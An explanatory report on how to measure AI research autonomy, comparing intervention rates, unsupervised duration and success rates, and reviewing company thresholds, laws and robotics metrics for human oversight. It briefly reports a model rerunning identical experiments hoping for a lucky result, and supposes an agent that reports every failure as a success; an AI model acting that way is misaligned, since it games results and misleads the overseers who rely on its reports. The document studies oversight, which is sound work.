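# Intervention frequency, unsupervised duration and reliability as measures of AI research autonomy

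## What does it mean to measure how autonomously an AI system does research?

An AI system's research autonomy is the extent to which it can carry out research without human help. Measuring it matters because proposals to slow or pause AI development often include a trigger such as "AI that can do AI research autonomously", and someone has to decide whether a given system meets that description. Three relevant measures are how often people intervene, how long the system works between human inputs, and how often its work succeeds.

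People can agree on how an AI system performed and still disagree about whether it is autonomous, because they use the word for different measures. Suppose a system receives a research task that would take an expert a week. It runs for six hours, during which a researcher corrects it twice, and about half of such attempts produce a result that meets the standard for the task. Someone who cares mostly about difficulty will call this system autonomous, since it did a week of expert work. Someone who takes "autonomous" to mean that nobody helps will disagree, because of the two corrections. A research manager who hoped to hand over the project and read only the final report would find about half of the reports unusable.

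### The basic terms

An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to take many steps towards a goal. For example, it might write some code, run it, read the error message and try again. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent more loosely as any AI system with tools that let it act, and notes that the field has not agreed on a definition.

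Roboticists have long treated autonomy as the ability to work for an extended period without a human operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) builds on this idea and defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement. Under this definition, autonomy is largely a setting that a developer can change by altering which actions need a person's permission, without making the agent better or worse at research.

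Capability, meaning how well the agent performs on tests, is separate from autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, makes the same distinction but observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* instead proposes scoring an agent from its orchestration code, the program that runs the model and connects it to its tools, according to the impact the agent can have and the oversight it works under. This method is cheap and safe because nobody has to run the agent, but it cannot establish whether the agent would finish a week's research. A threshold for AI research has to cover both properties, because an agent that works alone for a month does not speed up research if it produces nothing useful, and a very capable agent that needs a person at every step can go only as fast as that person.

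An autonomy threshold is a level of independent capability at which a company or government has said it will act, for example by adding safeguards or pausing development. Companies word these thresholds quite differently, but applying any of them requires a few more terms.

An intervention is any human act that changes, approves, corrects or stops an agent's work after someone has set the task. Studies differ in which acts they count. *HERA* (Gomez, Bittner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that measures quantum devices in a physics laboratory. The researchers counted every message the operator sent after granting the agent autonomy, however minor, except those resent because of a service outage. Dividing the count by a unit such as tasks or running hours gives an intervention rate. The agent in the opening example has a rate of two per task, or one for every three hours of running.

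Unsupervised duration is the clock time an agent works between one human input and the next. Human time is how long a skilled person needs for the task, and it measures the task's difficulty.

The success rate is the share of attempts at a defined set of tasks that meet a defined standard, and the reliability bar is the success rate that a threshold requires. The agent in the example would meet a bar of 50 percent but not one of 80 percent. A single percentage may not show how failures are distributed across tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements that the nonprofit evaluator METR updates from time to time, reports how GPT-5 performed on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who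 knew beforehand which tasks the model always fails could withhold them. Without that knowledge, the supervisor can expect roughly even odds of success on each new task.

### Why AI research has a threshold of its own

AI research is unusual because its product can do more of the research. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), published in November 2026, describes a feedback loop in which better AI systems take on more of the research, and the research yields better systems. The institute warns that the resulting speed-up could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others, argues that the loop could compress years of progress into months, and that humans may have little or no oversight of the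 research meanwhile. A threshold is meant to make someone act before that happens.

By August 2026, AI systems were completing 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier, according to Anthropic figures cited by GovAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the effect on speed. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises the result. Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI help, with substantial uncertainty. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

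AI systems already produce more work than people can easily check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* accordingly measures the share of research that AI performs separately from the quality of human oversight. AI research is still far from fully automated. AISI notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

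### Running time, human time and time between inputs

Reports about agents often give a number of hours without making clear what the hours measure. The number may be the clock time the agent ran, the time a person would have needed for the same task, or the time between human inputs. In the opening example, the agent ran for six hours on a task that would have taken a person about forty hours (a working week), and two corrections divided the run into three stretches averaging two hours.

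The most common mistake is to read human time as running time. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that METR had found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. Those 16 hours are human time, meaning how long the tasks would take a skilled person. METR states that its figures do not measure how long an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write code in one go where a person would work by trial and error. An agent could plausibly do a week of expert work in six hours, roughly a sevenfold speed-up.

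Different measures of autonomy can give very different results. In early 2026, Anthropic compared its own usage data with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours, with a 50 percent success rate. The usage data came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and measured the length of each turn, which runs from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Both sets of numbers can be correct, because METR tested what the model could do with no human taking part, while the usage data reflected what people asked it to do and how often they or the agent stopped the work.

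Running time is also a poor guide to difficulty, because it can rise or fall as agents improve. A better model may finish sooner, or it may run longer because it is more thorough, as happened in the experiments of Gomez and colleagues. They gave their agent a library of laboratory protocols in some sessions and withheld it in others. The two sessions without the protocols were the shortest, at about four hours each, and an expert judged that each either needed new measurements or did not answer the question at all. Two sessions with the protocols took 13 and 14 hours, and the expert rated both more highly. Much of a long run in such a laboratory is also instrument time, since one central measurement typically takes many hours regardless of who runs it.

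Waiting time also complicates the measurement. In one session, the agent stopped because of a possible electrical fault and sat idle for 11.4 hours until the operator made a decision about it. Gomez and colleagues excluded the wait from what they call active time but included it in wall-clock time. If they had reported only wall-clock time, the operator's slow reply would have made the agent seem to have worked on its own for longer than it had.

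An agent could run for weeks without doing any task that would take a person more than an hour. METR gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which it counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or copies of a model could split the work.

The table compares System A, the agent from the opening example, with System B, an invented system that tests many variants of one modest idea under closer supervision.

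| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Human time of the task | 40 hours | 8 hours |
| Clock time the agent runs | 6 hours | 12 hours |
| Interventions during the run | 2 | 7 |
| Average time between human inputs | 2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |

System A leads on human time and time between inputs, while System B leads on running time and success rate. Someone writing a press release could truthfully call either system more autonomous. A rule that referred only to agents "working for ten hours" would cover System B but not System A, even though System A does harder work with less help.

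### Why one number means little without the others

The measures also depend on one another. Suppose System A works on a six-hour task and has a 50 percent chance of making a mistake that ruins the result in each two-hour stretch. A supervisor steps in after the second and fourth hours and repairs whatever has gone wrong. Only the last two hours go unchecked, so half of the attempts succeed. Without the supervisor, all three stretches must go well, which happens in one attempt out of eight. With a check every hour, only the final hour is unchecked, and the success rate rises to about 71 percent. If the task takes twelve hours and the supervisor still steps in only twice, at even intervals, the last four hours go unchecked and the rate drops to 25 percent. These differences come entirely from the supervision and the task length, since the agent is the same in every case. Real supervisors miss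 things, and real mistakes do not occur at a steady rate, so the exact figures matter less than how much they differ.

A single intervention can decide whether a session succeeds. When Gomez and colleagues asked their agent to look for superconductivity in a new device, one session searched only part of the accessible range and concluded that the device did not superconduct. The operator sent one message pointing out that the agent had not searched the whole range, and the agent then found superconductivity. That session counts as a success only if at least one intervention is allowed. The researchers then added the lesson to the agent's protocol, and later sessions succeeded without a message. Counting interventions during those later sessions misses the human help, because it was given before they began.

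One way to handle the dependence is to report the success rate for each permitted number of interventions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, define a task completion rate of this kind:

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ interventions each}}{\text{all tasks attempted}}$$

At k = 0, the measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes alone. With k unlimited, it becomes an ordinary benchmark score. For a given set of runs, the score never falls as k grows, so two scores are comparable only at the same k. Kolluri and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared secure agents at k = 0 with unprotected agents that in effect had unlimited interventions, which made the security measures seem to reduce task completion more than they did. In their own work, interventions are human approvals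 of risky actions, and they assume that the human always approves. Their measure therefore reflects how often an agent needs permission, not how much it gains from advice of the kind that rescued the superconductivity search.

For chemistry agents, *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) similarly suggests dividing the number of points at which a human must approve by the number of consequential decisions in the workflow, and separately reporting the rate of completed research loops alongside this ratio. Systems with the same nominal level of autonomy can differ substantially on both measures.

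Unsupervised duration is tied to the required quality in the same way. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) models a workflow as a set of components, each of which can run for some maximum time, T\*, before a human has to review it. The minimum frequency of intervention is then the inverse:

$$f = \frac{1}{T^*}$$

Better agents and simpler workflows lengthen T\*, but so does a lower quality requirement. If an operator relaxes the standard and T\* goes from two hours to four, the number of necessary interventions halves even though the agent hasn't improved. This relation comes from a mathematical model, and T\* would be difficult to estimate for a real research agent. Still, it is a reason to distrust any claim that an agent can run longer unsupervised if the claim doesn't include a success rate.

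The same caution applies to a falling number of interventions. Among Anthropic's staff, the average fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per Claude Code session between August and December 2025. On its own, that drop could mean the agent needed less help or the staff had stopped paying attention. But the success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled over the same months, which makes inattention a much less likely explanation.

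For an outsider to be able to check it, a claim about research autonomy would therefore have to be something like "on tasks that take an expert a week, the agent succeeds in 80 percent of attempts, with at most one intervention per attempt and at least four hours between inputs." The claim needs the limits on human input because close supervision could raise a mediocre agent's success rate to 80 percent, and it needs the success rate because any agent could meet those limits if its owner left it running.

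## What do existing thresholds say about autonomy?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a threshold for AI research capability at which they will take extra precautions, but none of them sets a maximum number of interventions, a minimum unsupervised duration or a required success rate. They compare AI systems with human researchers, or they look at how fast AI is improving. METR has instead relied on time horizons. An agent's time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that the agent is likely to complete at a stated rate, such as half of its attempts.

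### The wording at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect in July has a threshold for AI that could do all the work of a large, elite research team or "dramatically accelerate" it. Anthropic considers the threshold met if either of two tests is positive. The substitution test is positive if Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set" of research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.

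Under the acceleration test, Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The automation of research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. By double the rate, Anthropic means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at baseline. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of ninefold. Two such years multiply to

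$$9 \times 9 = 81$$

so a lab would need something like an 81-fold gain in a single year. The baseline is also demanding. The new pace has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

The substitution test implies that agents get no help from research scientists or engineers, because the agents could replace all of them. Managers and executives would remain, and Anthropic sets no limit on how often they could step in. The acceleration test does not restrict human help. Staff could correct their agents every ten minutes, and the company would still cross the threshold if the agents had doubled the pace of progress.

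Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to pause. The company plans to log all critical AI development work, use AI to search the logs for threats, and publish what it finds, subject to outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that it cannot commit to them unilaterally. If it is clearly in the lead with a model that crosses the threshold, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

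OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High for self-improvement if its impact, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It reaches Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brings about a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to show how its practices fit new laws, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

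An assistant works for someone, so a model could reach High while a researcher checks everything it does. The Critical level is vague in a different way. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from existing AI, which already outperforms people in narrow areas. It also points out that OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the threshold. In the system card for GPT-5.5 (a report on the model's tests and risks), self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside organisation had evaluated.

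Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise has one level for the pace of AI progress and one for replacing researchers. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the acceleration level if its use has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers" working to improve AI at Google, at a comparable cost. The February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration, but the September version gives no number. The phrase "any team" is ambiguous, since it could mean at least one team or each of them.

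| Threshold | What it fixes | Interventions | Unsupervised duration | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution: "fully substitute for our entire set" | Whole research staff; cost within a factor of 5 | None from researchers; no limit for others | Open | Open |
| Anthropic, acceleration: "double the rate of progress" | Pace, baseline and a role for AI | Open | Open | Open |
| OpenAI, High: "research engineer assistant" | Seniority of the role; 2024 baseline | Open; "assistant" implies some | Open | Open |
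| OpenAI, Critical: "superhuman research-scientist agent" | Fivefold pace for several months, as an alternative to the role | Open; the level implies few | Open | Open |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration: "substantially accelerating" | Comparison with historical rates | Open | Open | Open |
| Google DeepMind, automation: "fully automate the work" | A research team; comparable cost | None from the team; no limit for others | Open | Open |

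### Comparing AI with a human job

A threshold that names a job is easy to picture, but the amount of supervision it implies depends on the job. In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels: fully automating entry-level research work, and dramatically accelerating AI progress. A new researcher usually has a manager who sets tasks, answers questions and checks results, so an agent could match a new researcher and still need several interventions a week. The current substitution test allows much less help because it covers the whole research staff, including the senior people who supervise the others.

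One of OpenAI's public goals refers to an even more junior role. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that OpenAI might totally fail. Altman did not specify a success rate or a limit on human help, and interns typically get more supervision than anyone else in a laboratory. Whether a system meets the intern goal therefore depends largely on what one expects of an intern. A system could also be a good intern and still fall well short of the High threshold in OpenAI's framework, which refers to a mid-career engineer.

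It is also hard to infer a success rate from a job title. Human researchers often run experiments that fail, and laboratories keep them on because they usually notice the failure and try something else. An agent with the same success rate that reported every failure as a success would be much less useful.

### Measuring the pace of progress

A threshold based on the pace of progress doesn't require anyone to decide which job an agent could do, but it can also be ambiguous, and Anthropic revised the wording of its threshold twice in 2026 to clarify it. The February version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Some readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic specified the rate of progress. Because research effort has diminishing returns, Anthropic expects that productivity would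 have to far more than double before the rate of progress doubled, if nothing else changed.

The July revision dealt with cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows. Suppose progress has been ninefold a year and would now drop to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, because without them a ninefold gain would take two years. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and a steady trend might just continue. The company concedes in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

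Under the July wording, a company's agents could do much of its research without meeting the acceleration test. The company would then have to rely on the substitution test, which is met only when the agents could replace everyone.

A pace threshold can still imply a limit on human involvement. METR made an argument of this kind in 2025 about speeding up AI researchers tenfold. It reasoned that this would require close to full automation of engineering, because reviewing, correcting and understanding an AI's code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. If r is the human time that the work still takes, as a fraction of what it took without AI, and the number of people stays the same, then

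$$\text{speed-up} \le \frac{1}{r}$$

A tenfold speed-up requires r to be 0.1 or less. For a twofold speed-up, people could still spend half of their former time on checking and corrections. Anthropic's acceleration test would allow less time than that, because doubling progress is harder than doubling productivity, but nobody knows how much less. The formula limits only the total time people spend, so it allows many short interventions or one long one.

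### Setting a time horizon

Earlier company policies came closer to a measurable standard. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic tested models on tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, described its high level of autonomy partly through research tasks that would take an engineer new to the code about a month. Both companies have since dropped these descriptions from their thresholds. OpenAI did so as part of a wider simplification. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer guidance on evaluating them, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company also stopped distinguishing low from medium risk.

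Anthropic moved away from fixed tests in 2024 because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and because predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger the threshold too early. It continued to use research tasks to rule out dangerous capability, and equated scores on them to hours of expert work. One task was to speed up code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of work, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speed-up. The model passed the 4-hour and 8-hour marks on every task, and the 40-hour mark on two of the three tasks that had one. Anthropic concluded that the tasks could no longer show that a model was below the threshold.

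Another weakness of these scores as evidence of autonomy is that they don't measure how often the agent succeeds, which a researcher delegating a week of work needs to know. Anthropic reported the agent's best speed-up on the chip task and its highest score on a robot-control task, so one excellent attempt among several would be enough to score well.

METR attached reliability levels to its time horizons in its 2025 assessments of OpenAI models. It was looking for AI that could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise cause a rapid intelligence explosion. METR found it very unlikely that further incremental development of GPT-5 would produce such AI. It estimated that GPT-5 could complete tasks that take humans 2 hours 17 minutes with a 50 percent success rate, but only 26-minute tasks with an 80 percent success rate. The figures for its successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, were 2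 hours 42 minutes and about 30 minutes.

METR then projected how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months. Its worst case was a 50 percent horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it believed most other extrapolations would give less than 20 hours. METR considered even 20 hours too low for catastrophic risk from automated research. It used the 20-hour figure as a ceiling on what the models were likely to reach, not as a threshold for dangerous capability.

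Reliability was a large part of the reasoning. An agent with a 20-hour horizon at 50 percent fails half the time on tasks of that length. METR expected the 80 percent horizon to be about a quarter as long, or roughly five hours, so agents would fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. It doubted that such agents could work with the minimal oversight that a tenfold speed-up requires.

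METR also thought that benchmarks overstated what agents could do in real settings. Agents that solved hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. In its early 2025 study of experienced open-source developers, METR found little or no productivity gain from AI, even though the 50 percent horizon was already about an hour.

The argument was reasonable for late 2025 but soon became dated. METR later estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeds the worst case it had projected for OpenAI. By October 2026, METR also saw AI speeding up progress at Anthropic. This does not contradict the 2025 finding, because a tenfold speed-up of researchers is a far higher bar than a doubling of progress. But a time horizon too short for METR's threshold may be long enough for Anthropic's. The 2025 assessment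 was also not fully independent. METR relied on assurances from OpenAI without verifying them, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text.

### How companies have decided whether they crossed the line

As models became too capable for its tests, Anthropic had to rely more on its staff's opinions. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level research work, the threshold then in force. But it acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

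For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50 percent chance of being able to do so after three more months of work on its scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. Respondents reported that the model was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, checking its own work and following instructions, among other things.

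Anthropic did not discuss the question with the respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would have lowered the numbers, as it had with the previous model. If discussion changes people's answers, they were probably imagining different jobs or different amounts of supervision. A survey that specified the tasks, the permitted interventions and the success rate would be easier to interpret, though 18 people would still be a small sample.

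Anthropic based the decision mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, rather than on the survey. The officer concluded from talking with employees and watching them work that the model did not seem close to replacing researchers. Anthropic published examples of the model's failures to illustrate this. In one session, a user found four independent factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, and kept finding errors after asking it twice to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of which repeated identical code in the hope of a lucky measurement.

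The tutorial is evidence about interventions, since a person had to catch each mistake. But Anthropic picked the examples from internal reports of problems, so they don't show how often such failures occur. An intervention rate across all such sessions would have been more informative and would have let outsiders compare one model with the next.

Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5, describing it as not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. By then, it had become harder to rule out that a model met the acceleration test than that it met the substitution test. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible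 that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in Anthropic's private report, just below the threshold of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. The measurement is far too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated a doubling in its companion assessment, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version of that assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted evidence.

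On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models. A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said, with uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the acceleration test counts expected as well as observed progress.

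Including expectations makes sense for a warning threshold, because benchmark scores show faster research only after it has happened. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that it failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. However, outsiders cannot check the decision. As Zinner points out, the prospectus does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when.

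By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. It also found that AI was automating some components of the research while humans remained involved. The two companies may be progressing differently, but without a common measure of human involvement, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from their definitions.

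### Laws and declarations

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) mentions human intervention, but in the context of harm rather than research. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. One way for an incident to qualify is for a model to carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The law does not specify how much supervision is meaningful, so a company and a prosecutor could disagree about whether an employee glancing at a log once a day is enough. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own capability thresholds.

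The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, addresses AI research more directly. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of loss of control, and names "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as one possible source. It also lists operating autonomously and automating AI research as separate capabilities to consider. Developers who sign the code have to define measurable risk tiers but choose the measures themselves, so they could use a time horizon, a survey or a comparison with a job.

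The strictest wording is in a set of red lines that a group of Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing in March 2024. Under one of them, no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", which includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. Unlike the company thresholds, this red line depends on whether humans are involved, and it applies whether or not progress speeds up.

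The red line is hard to apply because approval and assistance are different things. Suppose a manager approves a plan with one click, and an agent then spends a month designing, training and testing its successor. The manager has given explicit approval but contributed nothing to the research. If the click also counts as assistance, almost any company could comply without changing how it works. If assistance means a real contribution to the research, the agent has crossed the line, and someone would have to decide how large a contribution is enough.

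## What counts as a human intervention, and how can it be counted?

Counting interventions has the same problem as the Beijing red line, because a manager's click and a new research plan would each add one to the total. A useful count therefore needs a sensible unit and has to record what kind of help people gave and whether the agent needed it.

### Kinds of intervention

| Kind | Example | Effect on the work |
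|---|---|---|
| Approving a step | The agent asks to start an expensive training run, and a researcher agrees | The agent's plan goes ahead unchanged |
| Answering a question | The agent asks which of two datasets to use | The agent gains information or a preference it lacked |
| Correcting an error | A researcher notices that test data has leaked into the training data | The agent repairs part of its work |
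| Changing direction | A researcher tells the agent to drop its hypothesis and test another | The agent replaces most of its remaining plan |
| Stopping the run | A researcher shuts the agent down because it is overspending | The work ends early |
| Rejecting the result | A researcher reads the final report and refuses to use it | The run finishes, but its product is wasted |

People usually give approvals and answers when the agent asks for them, so they can do something else in the meantime. Corrections and changes of direction often depend on a person noticing a problem that the agent missed, so someone has to be watching. Two agents with the same intervention rate can therefore take up very different amounts of a supervisor's attention.

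Rejections of an AI's work are easy to leave out of an intervention count because they happen after the run. A company could move all of its checks to the end and truthfully claim that no one intervened during any run, even if its staff threw away half of the AI's reports. An evaluator therefore has to count each rejection as either an intervention or a failure.

An intervention matters to the extent that the run would have gone differently without it, so one change of direction can matter more than a hundred approvals. Suppose an agent asks for permission a hundred times during a five-day project, and its supervisor always agrees. A program that approved every request automatically would have produced the same result. But if the supervisor sends one message at the end of the first day, pointing out that an earlier experiment has already disproved the agent's hypothesis, that message saves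 four days of useless work.

Approvals matter when the supervisor might refuse, but they are weak evidence that a system is under control. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that can do so after a user's simple approval. It also says that bored users might approve requests without reading them. A log of approvals is more informative if it includes the number of refusals.

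### Did the agent need the help?

People also step in when they don't have to. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe users who intervened before the robot had detected a problem, for example because they saw it wandering into a dead end. They add that users who don't trust a robot will intervene much sooner. A high intervention rate can therefore reflect a supervisor's lack of trust as well as a weak agent.

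A trial without help can tell these apart. Suppose a laboratory runs ten attempts at a task with a supervisor present. The supervisor intervenes in eight of them, and nine succeed. The laboratory then runs ten more attempts with nobody available, and six succeed. If help never turns a success into a failure, then

$$\text{share of attempts that needed help} \approx p_{\text{with help}} - p_{\text{alone}} = 0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$$

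Help changed the outcome in about three of ten attempts, so about five of the eight assisted attempts would have ended the same way without it. Ten attempts of each kind are too few for a firm estimate, and help that didn't change the outcome may still have saved time or improved the work. The laboratory also has to tell the agent that nobody will reply. Otherwise, an agent that could have used its own judgment might wait indefinitely for an answer.

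An evaluator can sometimes test the effect of a particular intervention by saving the state of a software agent just before a person steps in, then letting a copy continue without the help. This doesn't work if the agent has already altered something that nobody can restore, such as a laboratory sample. Waymo, a driverless-car company, similarly simulated what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles of driving, reports the cases in which the simulated car touched another road user.

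*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an "assisted evaluation" to find the least help an agent needs to pass. The evaluator sets a pass mark and runs the agent alone. If the agent fails, a user joins in, giving only approvals and refusals. If it fails again, the user adds advice, and so on until the agent passes. This could take five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level of help that seems most likely to be enough. The result depends partly on capability, because a better agent will pass with less help.

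### Choosing a unit

Suppose a laboratory replaces its research agent and wants to know whether the new one needs less help. Both agents finish every task they receive.

| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 20 | 12 |
| Sessions | 10 | 4 |
| Running time | 40 hours | 12 hours |
| Finished tasks | 5 | 4 |
| Human time of those tasks | 100 hours | 120 hours |
| **Interventions per session** | 2 | 3 |
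| **Interventions per running hour** | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Interventions per finished task** | 4 | 3 |
| **Interventions per hour of human time** | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The new agent seems to need more help per session and per running hour, but less per finished task and per hour of human time. Its rate per running hour has doubled mainly because it works faster. Users can also easily change the rate per session without changing the agent, by splitting the same work into more sessions.

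Human time is probably the best of these units for a threshold on AI research, because it relates the amount of help to the amount of research done. However, estimating it takes a lot of work when the research is open-ended. Interventions per finished task are easier to measure, but a laboratory could lower that rate by assigning smaller tasks. Either measure should include help given on failed attempts. Otherwise, an agent that received ten corrections and then failed would seem to have needed none.

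### How likely is a run with no interventions?

An average rate can be turned into the chance that a run of a given length goes untouched. The simplest model assumes that interventions arrive independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. If we divide a run of T hours into n short stretches, each has a chance of about λT/n of containing an intervention, so the chance that none of them does is about (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter, this approaches

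$$P(\text{no interventions in } T \text{ hours}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

At one intervention per 8 hours, an 8-hour run goes untouched 37 percent of the time. A 40-hour run does so only 0.7 percent of the time, since

$$e^{-40/8} = e^{-5} \approx 0.007$$

The rate would have to fall to one intervention per 58 hours for half of all 40-hour runs to finish without any, and to one per 380 hours for 90 percent to do so. An agent that often completes a working day without intervention may therefore still be far from able to complete a working week without it.

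The model fails when interventions cluster. A confused agent may need several messages to sort out one problem. If interventions always come in bursts of five, with one burst per 40 hours on average, the rate is still one intervention per 8 hours, but 37 percent of 40-hour runs have none. Differences between tasks have a similar effect. If half of the runs need no help and the other half need it every 4 hours, the average rate is again one intervention per 8 hours, but about half of all 40-hour runs have none.

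Regular check-ins cause the opposite error. If a supervisor looks in every morning and always makes a suggestion, no 40-hour run will go without an intervention. The intervention rate can also drop to zero overnight because everyone is asleep, whether or not the agent is doing well. A laboratory could avoid most of these problems by publishing the full distribution of gaps between interventions, along with the hours when someone was watching.

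### Neglect tolerance in robotics

Roboticists faced similar questions when they wanted one person to operate several robots. Olsen and Goodrich measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect tolerance, meaning how long an operator can ignore it before its performance falls below a set level. Their example was a simple robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets an obstacle, then waits. The more obstacles there are, the sooner it stops, so neglect tolerance depends on the surroundings as well as the robot.

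Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, combined this neglect time (NT) with interaction time (IT), the time a person is expected to need to bring a robot back to peak performance. Together, they give an upper limit on the number of identical, independent robots that one person can run, known as the fan-out:

$$\text{fan-out} = 1 + \frac{NT}{IT}$$

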